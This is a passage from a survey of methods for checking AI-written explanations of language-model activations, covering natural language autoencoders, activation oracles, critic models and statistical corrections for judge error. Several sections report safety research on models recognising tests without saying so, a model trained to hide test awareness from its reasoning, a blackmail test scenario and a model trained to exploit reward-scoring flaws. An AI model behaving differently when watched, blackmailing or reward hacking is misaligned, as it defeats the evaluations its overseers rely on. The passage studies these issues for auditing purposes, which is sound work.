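Nobody can check a reading of a network's activations by looking at the numbers, so researchers have had to test these readings indirectly. They have used both critics and altered data more fully for activations than for other kinds of system data.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how two models learn to turn an activation into English and back:

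1. The network under study reads a text up to some token (a word or part of a word), and the researchers record its activation there, h.
2. A model called the *verbaliser* receives h and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
3. Another model, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and produces its best guess at the activation, ĥ.
4. The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor adjusts to make it smaller, and the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

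The verbaliser is the reader here, and both models start as copies of the network under study. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

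This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to that style. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

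### Checking descriptions against the text

Many claims in a description are about the text the network was reading, and a critic can check those. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract such claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, judge each one against the text, and sort them by how specific they were.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share supported by the text |
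|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation from the text | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage on Korean records did not mention. The critic was generally reliable but sometimes miscategorised claims, so the exact percentages matter less than the large gap between themes and other kinds of claims. Anthropic's auditors therefore read the descriptions for their themes and give little weight to a single name or quotation.

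Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim that recurs. They ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Agreement across tokens is better evidence than agreement among ten answers to the same question, because each token has its own activation. But all ten activations come from one passage and are described by the same verbaliser, so it could repeat the same mistake. Themes probably also recur more easily than details, which would explain part of the result.

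The reconstructor can also be used to check claims. If deleting a claim from the description makes the reconstruction worse, the claim contained information about the activation. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results for individual texts were noisy, so the reconstructor provides at most weak evidence about any one claim.

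The share of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, even though true claims help reconstruction more. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models. As the FVE rose, so did an index that combines unsupported claims with writing faults, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and their critic judged 76% to 93% of the claims unsupported or contradicted. The critic and the networks were different from those in Anthropic's study, so these figures don't contradict the ones for Opus 4.6.

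The same descriptions were useful for prediction. A model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. To test whether the descriptions captured more than the topic, Lek and colleagues swapped them between closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who had lent the book. Before the reconstruction training, the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the swapped one did (geometric mean). After a few hundred training steps, it made the answer about three to eleven times as probable. The descriptions therefore depended increasingly on the data, even as more of their claims became unsupported.

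### How a false description can work

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, and that a false description can contain enough. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offers three different names, all wrong. The description could still convey that the text was in the middle of revealing somebody's real name, which may be most of the information the reconstructor needs.

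In an experiment that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many claims in each verbaliser's descriptions were true of the text.

| Starting summaries | Final FVE | True claims before reconstruction training | True claims after |
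|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made true statements roughly ten times as often as the other. An auditor who knew only the FVE could not have identified the more truthful version.

A likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. The final passage of a description, which deals with that word, affects the reconstruction far more than the other passages do. An autoencoder trained on final passages alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have been false in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode.

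The researchers also planted an opinion by adding the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary. Training removed it completely within 100 steps. A fixed sentence takes up space and carries no information about a particular activation, so the verbaliser gets more reward by dropping it. This result is reassuring about irrelevant biases in Claude's summaries, but not about false claims that vary with the text.

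The experiment used a small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, while Anthropic had used 100,000 for the same model. Opus 4.6's autoencoder had a lower FVE of 0.61 but made far more true claims, so the percentages in the table are weak evidence about the readers Anthropic uses in its audits. The finding that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description does matter for those readers.

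### Training a more accurate verbaliser

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the usual training scores a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the description correctly rules out up and down. The reconstructor's safest guess is the average of left and right, which cancel out. Its expected error is therefore the same as it was without the description, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

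Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the description for helping to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", a description that rules out "up" is enough to identify it as "right". The next table compares the two methods. The usefulness column gives the accuracy of a model that answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

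| Network | Unsupported claims: usual training | Unsupported claims: Flow-NLA | Usefulness: usual training | Usefulness: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is a clear improvement at almost no cost in usefulness, but most claims were still unsupported.

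*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment that rewarded the verbaliser when a critic, Claude Opus 4.8, judged its claims accurate. When the reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbaliser wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the critic wrote of a "likely university setting". Adding the reward for just the last 50 training steps made the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

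The critic's instructions are to neither reward nor penalise claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. The reward therefore doesn't directly train the verbaliser to be accurate about what the model is thinking, which is what auditors most want to know.

### Claims about what the model is thinking

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their confabulation study covers claims about the text, not claims about the model's thinking. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the verbaliser output "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A critic cannot determine, even from the whole transcript, whether Opus 4.6 represented any such suspicion.

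A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so they changed things that ought to affect that belief and predicted in which direction the descriptions of its activations would change. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

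| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | More awareness in tests | Above 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% for ordinary coding sessions |
| Push the activations towards or away from "this is a test" | More or less awareness | Moved as predicted on all six tests |
| Rewrite the test questions to look like real requests | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all eleven tests, with several differences small enough to be noise |

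On 7 of the 10 tests above 5%, the model never voiced any suspicion, so reading its output would have missed this entirely.

The 4% is the noise floor, the rate at which the method flags transcripts that are not tests. It comes from 2 of 50 coding sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, and a 6% score on a test would not be clearly above the noise floor. The noise floor also depends on how many tokens are sampled, so sampling more tokens requires measuring it again. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.08% per description would flag 4% of transcripts, and a rate of 1% would flag about 40%.

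Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the verbaliser may have picked up only the topic. Šekrst and Geld see this weakness in the whole experiment. Test questions differ from real requests in their wording, format and artificiality. An activation that represented only "this looks like a multiple-choice exam" would also respond to all three changes, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The experiment is good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that the difference is a belief.

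Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept part of this. They claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, and they advise using it to compare tests, because a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own output did, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell in the short passage that expressed suspicion.

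It would help to have a label for each conversation showing whether the model believes it is being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained an open model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the share of answers with the symbol from 5.0% to 94.3%. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, but ten probes, 22 measures from a tool that translates activations into likely words, and a set of question-answering readers all failed to do so reliably. They did not test natural language autoencoders, which would be a natural next step. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because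 the evidence that it tracks a belief again comes from changing the prompt and measuring how often the symbol appears.

### Editing a description and following a lead

A researcher can also test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to "mouse" or "house".

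The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might have promoted that word without touching any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change did, although the edit did not tell the model to choose an odd number. The behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the change may work like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, the result shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief about rewards.

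More convincing support came from a lead that people could check outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to the user as Russian well before the model wrote any Russian, and in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, searched the data, and found such examples. The descriptions helped the researchers decide where to look, but didn't prove anything themselves. Because this is a success story, it doesn't show how many other leads led to no finding.

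### Do descriptions reveal more than the text?

A description may be accurate but useless if anyone could have written it after reading the text. Activations preserve much of the text that produced them, so a verbaliser can recover that text and draw its own conclusions from it. Researchers call this *text inversion*.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in two older methods, using questions such as which currency a country uses. One method trains a verbaliser to answer questions about activations, and the other inserts an activation into the prompt of an untrained model. Their baseline was the same model given the text but no activations.

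| Network | Trained verbaliser | Untrained verbaliser | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The activations added nothing in this test. Li and colleagues then trained a network on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, that the verbaliser had not been trained on. The network learned the facts, but neither method could extract any of them. When they instead trained only the verbaliser on the facts, it gave the right answer to 12% to 50% of the questions while reading the activations of a network that had never learned the facts. A faithful reading of those activations would have contained no answers. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, because each question had ten or fewer possible answers.

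Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on most of their tests too. Better evidence comes from networks trained to play Taboo, which give hints about a word they must never say, so the verbaliser can't copy the word from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of twelve such networks included the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined, even though the autoencoders had been trained only on the original networks. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), the verbaliser described how a Taboo network's activations differed from those of its original, and recovered the word for most of the networks.

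*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that the word "moon" appeared far more often in descriptions of the very start of the network's turn than anywhere else. A verbaliser might infer the word from hints in the text, but at that point the network has not yet written any hints in that turn.

The same paper tested whether descriptions reveal information that a network has encoded but can't report. It prompted Qwen3-8B, with 32 wordings, to identify an author's age group, native language or historical period. With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor who only wants to know the author's native language would do better to give the text to a stronger model. The descriptions are useful for finding out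 what the weaker network has encoded, although the verbaliser, rather than the network, may have made the final inference.

An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from a fictitious Oxford study, to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. AI agents with an autoencoder could identify the cause of this behaviour without seeing the training data, and some descriptions named the study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the study and may not have read it from the activations. This ambiguity matters mainly to an auditor who wants to know what the model was processing when it gave a particular answer, rather than what it has learned.

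### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the secret word?" Anthropic describes training oracles on questions with known answers and on guessing the words before or after an activation. These oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, including Taboo. Anthropic also warns that an oracle might report its own understanding instead of the other model's, and in the worst case "confabulate plausible guesses".

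*Current activation oracles are hard to use* found that an oracle often gave wrong or uninformative readings of Qwen3-32B's activations. When the model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict the number. It answered "10" to one question about the activations and usually "12" to another, whether the true answer was −8,369 or 138. On harder problems, 49.4% of its answers were too generic to be informative, such as saying that the model was uncertain about its calculations. When the model was working out how fast ice cubes melt in a frying pan, the oracle said the model was thinking about how many eggs two hens had laid.

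One experiment in the same study kept the words fixed and changed the state of the network. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B some puzzles with all the necessary information and others with a key fact missing. They took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its work on the complete puzzles and inserted them into its work on the incomplete ones. They then used the oracle to determine from the activations for those phrases whether the model was missing information. The oracle's answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete puzzles. This is an unusually good altered-data test because the oracle can't pass it by text inversion. But the result doesn't show whether the oracle failed to use the difference in the network's state or whether those activations contained too little of it.

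The researchers caution that the oracle might have ranked the correct number just below "10", and that they may have used the tool badly. The oracle also detected a faint "pirate" signal added to the activations before any sign of it appeared in the model's text. This may help explain its success at Taboo, since training a network on one secret may leave a similarly constant trace. The researchers remain optimistic about the general approach, and suggest training oracles on reasoning transcripts and training them to express uncertainty.

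In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training to make oracles invent less and answer less vaguely. They report that the oracles became only marginally more capable but substantially more pleasant to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer doesn't show how certain the oracle is, and discusses measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agree. That measure would rate an oracle that always answers "10" as very confident.

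Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see an advantage in their autoencoder receiving the same general instruction every time. An oracle can base a guess on the question it is asked, as happened with the models that described missing images. If a verbaliser mentions Russian when nobody asked about languages, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

### Predicting what a model would do

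Explanations should help people predict behaviour. If a model made an error because a variable had a misleading name, renaming the variable should prevent the error. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Would this change your answer?* to test interpretability tools on thousands of naturally occurring behaviours, mostly in real conversations.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a function that returns random numbers. After an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The investigator ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points,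 and false if it had changed it by at most 15.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few components from a large learned set. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either network tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings.

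The predictors used the tools. For the random-number function, the autoencoder's description helped by mentioning a number "between min and max". Other descriptions misled the predictor or left out what mattered, which cancelled the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, which the predictor could already see in the conversation. But they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the true claims. A single activation is a snapshot, so it may not contain the causal link that the predictor needs.

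Anthropic uses these tools in its safety reports, and Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the result means for those reports. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding mistakes, and a plan to deceive a grader might leave a clearer trace. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, which is a different question from what it would have done. But a claim such as "the model thought it had permission" is only reassuring if the model would have behaved differently without permission. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims from these tools are suggestive evidence at most until somebody tests them by experiment. They also note that most case studies in safety reports don't compare the tool with reading the transcript. Without this comparison, readers can't tell how much the tool contributed.

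### Descriptions of networks that learned nothing

A description can be accurate and specific to its data and still reveal nothing that the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomised the weights of copies of the Pythia language models, as in the BERT experiment described earlier, and trained sparse autoencoders on both the originals and the copies. A language model then read the passages where each component was most active and wrote an explanation, such as a topic or a kind of word.

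An explanation's score measures how well a language model can use it to judge whether the marked words in passages are the right ones. On the largest network, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced each word's initial numbers with fresh noise every time the word appeared. Scores in this control were close to chance, so the method can give low scores when the data has nothing to explain.

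The random networks did well because they respond to the same word in the same way each time. A component that responds only to the word "river" is easy to explain correctly, but a network can contain one without having learned anything. Heap and colleagues used the entropy formula given earlier to measure how widely each component's activity was spread across different words. The spread stayed low in random networks but increased in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the components there represented more abstract ideas.

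Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing explanations with those from a randomised network, and measuring how abstract they are as well as how accurate. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless. A random network still transforms its input, and the explanations may describe that transformation correctly. The gap between trained and random versions was also wider for the smallest networks.

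The same comparison would suit natural language autoencoders. A verbaliser trained on a random network's activations might make many true claims about the text, and a critic would correctly accept them.

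## Testing the reader and the critic together

The critic and the altered-data baseline each miss a fault that the other catches. The critic can pass a vague reading. The baseline can pass a reading full of false details, because such a reading can still depend on the data, as Lek and colleagues found for descriptions of activations. An engineer can test for both faults in one experiment.

### Two readings and two tables

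Suppose the engineer has the web service's metrics for two weeks. The week that needs explaining serves as the real data, and the other as the altered data. The reader writes about each week in a separate session with the same instructions, and the critic checks both readings against each week's table. Each of the four checks gives the share of a reading's claims that the table supports. The invented percentages below illustrate the main patterns.

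| Reading of the real week: real table / other table | Reading of the other week: other table / real table | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20% | 90% / 20% | The reader uses the data and invents little |
| 40% / 10% | 40% / 10% | The reader uses the data but invents a lot |
| 90% / 85% | 90% / 85% | The claims are generic, the weeks are very alike, or the critic ignores the table |
| 75% / 25% | 25% / 75% | The reader wrote much the same thing both times, and it happens to suit the real week |
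| 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | The reader invents nearly everything, or the critic flags nearly everything |

To catch a reader that repeats itself, an engineer also needs to check its reading of the other week. Suppose the instructions mention an outage, and the reader describes the same rising errors for both weeks. Only the real week had an outage, so the real table supports 75% of the description and the other table supports 25%. An engineer who checked only the first reading would conclude that it was highly specific to its data. The second reading reveals the mistake because it fits the real week's table better than its own.

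The *support gap* is the share of a reading's claims that its own data support, minus the share that the swapped data support. Suppose a reading contains 20 claims. Its own week supports 15 of them (75%) and another week supports 12 (60%), so the gap is 15 percentage points. If the 12 are all among the 15, then 12 claims fit either week, three fit only the right week, and five fit neither. A critic that checked the reading only against its own week would correctly report that 75% of the claims are supported, but would miss that most of the claims fit either week.

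Three claims are also weak evidence, because all three would favour the right week one time in eight if each was equally likely to fit either week. The engineer therefore needs many pairs of weeks, and should average the gaps of both readings in each pair. The reader that gives the same reading for both weeks has gaps of +50 and −50 points, which average to zero.

### Testing the critic in the same run

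All four results depend on the critic, so the engineer should measure its recall and false-alarm rate in the same run. Measuring recall requires claims known to be false. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an automatic checker of AI papers by inserting 90 mistakes into 15 papers and running the checker three times on each. The recall figure covers only the inserted mistakes, because nobody knew how many the papers already contained. People reviewed 316 problems the checker flagged in 60 published papers to measure its precision.

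The planted claims should be plausible. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of error in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. On small batches, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, such as "fragile" in place of "robust". The samples are small, but a critic's recall on absurd claims is a poor guide to whether it would catch a plausible unsupported claim, such as a deployment at 11:40.

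The amount of data in the test should also match real use. Gemini found 18 of 30 planted errors when it received three or seven papers at a time, but only 4 of 144 when it received eight. It didn't report any difficulty with the larger batches, and it invented errors in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel". The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses, so it may have failed to open them. Parekh and colleagues ran each test only once, but their advice to use a program to check that every reported phrase exists is easy to follow.

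To measure false alarms, the engineer adds claims that a person or program has confirmed, including paraphrases and calculations. Each planted claim should have a true counterpart with nearly the same wording. Otherwise a critic could score well by flagging every claim that mentions a deployment.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a test on this principle. They checked whether critics notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. For each of 48 replaced standards, they wrote one wrong answer and three correct ones:

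- The wrong answer cited the old standard.
- One correct answer cited the new standard.
- Another cited the old standard, but for a date before the replacement.
- The last cited a different old standard, which a newer one had updated without replacing.

A critic that flags anything old would catch every wrong answer, but it would also flag correct ones. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date. Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the critic gave the right reason.

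The researchers then tested how critics use an incomplete record. The critics always received the text of both documents, and in some runs also a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the standards, the researchers had removed the replacement from this record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

| Critic | Wrong answers caught from the texts alone | Caught when the faulty record was added |
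|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Warning the critics that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. System data often include incomplete records. For example, a deployment log might omit a release even though another log shows the software's version number changing at 11:40. A critic might trust the deployment log and accept the claim "There were no deployments that day", so the test should include a few such contradictions.

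Finally, the engineer should test the critic without the data. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a critic check sentences from news summaries with and without the original article. Without it, the critic flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With it, the critic flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones, so an engineer who measured only recall would have preferred the critic without the article.

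Kumar and colleagues also tested a critic with the wrong source. On error-free answers, it raised an average of 12.4 flags per answer with no source, 20.9 with the wrong source, and 7.5 with the right one. They count the extra flags as false because the answers were correct according to the right source. But many of those flags are right if the critic's task is to judge whether the supplied document supports the answer. In the four-way test, a critic should therefore flag more claims when it receives the wrong week's data.

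### Correcting for the critic's errors

Once the engineer knows the critic's recall and false-alarm rate, the number of flags can give an estimate of the number of unsupported claims. As in the formula for precision, u is the true share of unsupported claims, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

flagged rate = ur + (1 − u)f

Solving for u gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

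If a critic flags 17% of claims, and has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the true rate of unsupported claims is (17 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 10%. This matches the earlier example, in which a critic raised 34 flags on 200 claims and 20 of the claims were unsupported.

The formula comes from medical screening, where it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the flagged rate and the critic's measured error rates. If the engineer measured those error rates on 100 planted and 100 verified claims, the interval around the 10% estimate would run from 0% to about 20%, which is too wide to be much use. With 1,000 claims from readings, 400 verified claims and 100 planted ones, it narrows to about 5% to 15%. The extra verified claims help most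 here because nearly all the claims are supported, so the false-alarm rate affects the estimate more than recall does.

The correction gives a negative answer if the critic's flagged rate is lower than its false-alarm rate, such as 8% against 10%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a critic of a deployed AI agent that flagged nothing in one batch, and concludes that only human checks could then put any limit on the true rate. The paper also warns that recall and the flagged rate must count the same thing. An engineer can't combine recall per reading with a flagged rate per claim.

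### When the critic errs more on one kind of data

The correction also assumes the critic's error rates stay the same wherever the engineer applies it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often different reviewers' points are similar. Its calibration examples included no pairs from two human reviewers, so the paper assumes the error rates carry over to those pairs and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

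The assumption that the critic's error rates are the same on both tables could easily be wrong for the support gap. In the example with 20 claims, suppose the critic had 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It flagged 25% of the claims against their own week's table and 40% against the other week's. Correcting both figures for these error rates gives 21% and 43% unsupported, which widens the gap from 15 to 21 points. But if the false-alarm rate was 30% on the other week's table, the second figure should be (40 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 20%. The gap then disappears, because the critic's extra false alarms had produced all 21 points.

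Critics sometimes make more false alarms on swapped data. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers gave judges a question, an answer and a wrong reference answer swapped in for the original. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference, apparently because they trusted their own knowledge more than the reference. Accuracy generally fell further when the swapped reference was random than when it was plausible, which is another reason to swap in data from a similar week.

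*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one shared correction to a judge's scores for two models can mislead. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judge models scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. The shared correction widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting each model's score separately avoided the confident mistake, but for one judge the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

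### Crayton's test of a comparison

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this problem. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Each question appeared under six prompt conditions, including one with a request to reconsider and one that put pressure on the model by insisting that the invented thing was real. An automatic scorer labelled each answer by whether it made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. The scorer used fixed rules for clear answers and a language model for ambiguous ones.

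Crayton checked the scorer against another model, Mistral Large 3, in three audits. The first used 550 cases chosen for their difficulty, and the scorer's F1 was 0.67. The second used 48 answers from each condition, with equal numbers from each model, and F1 was 0.92. For one condition, the share of flags that were correct was 63% in the difficult sample and 97% in the balanced one. Testing a critic on unusually hard planted claims can therefore reveal its weaknesses, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

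The overall score in the balanced audit was good, but results differed widely between conditions. The scorer wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable answers (2.6%) in one condition and 7 of 21 (33.3%) in another. These samples are small, and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates in all six conditions (p = 0.11).

The third audit addressed the comparison itself. It labelled the answers to four follow-up prompts for each of 300 model-question pairs, 1,200 in all. The neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. The "certainty" prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and the "confidence" prompt also stated that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The last prompt told the model to assume the thing existed and answer directly. The table shows the differences in the rate of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

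| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 (95% interval) | A second rater, MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus "assume it exists" | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The scorer overstated the effect of the certainty prompt by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8), and the remaining 2.3 points could easily be chance. The other two comparisons kept their direction. The scorer was therefore reliable enough for some comparisons but not others, and no one could have told which from its overall F1.

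Crayton also tried correcting each condition separately with the Rogan–Gladen formula. For the confidence prompt, this reduced the difference from +11.3 to +3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The 48 calibration answers per condition were too few for the correction to be useful. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates requires about 292 acceptable answers per condition, and that detecting a difference the size of the largest one observed requires about 20.

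The study's main weakness is that both raters were language models. They disagreed on only 57 of the 1,200 answers, but they could make the same mistakes, and Crayton collected no human labels. The result for the certainty prompt is also fragile, since changing seven of its 600 labels could erase the 2.3-point difference.

Some comparisons were unfair, and no correction could fix them. A model told to assume a film exists may describe it hypothetically without being wrong. Similarly, an engineer who asks the reader to "explain the outage" one week and "describe the metrics" another is comparing two requests as well as two tables.

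The best equivalent of the third audit for the four-way test is to have a person check a sample of the same claims against both tables. If the person's support gap is close to the critic's, the engineer can rely on the critic for the remaining claims.

### Hiding labels and fixing the rules

The critic should not know which reading came from the real data. Popov (2026) found in *Same Text, Different Filename* that even a filename can affect a model's judgement. Popov asked three models to score four texts for writing quality from 0 to 10, changing only the filename in the prompt to names such as "Document_from_Claude.md", and collected 10,944 scores.

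The average effects were small, around 0.1 to 0.2 points, but they varied by text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival model, and scored another 0.56 points lower, so an engineer can't measure the average bias once and subtract it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models stopped favouring their own selections when they didn't know whose selections they were judging. The simplest remedy is to give every table and reading a random code, since the critic could infer what to expect from a filename like "week2_shuffled.csv".

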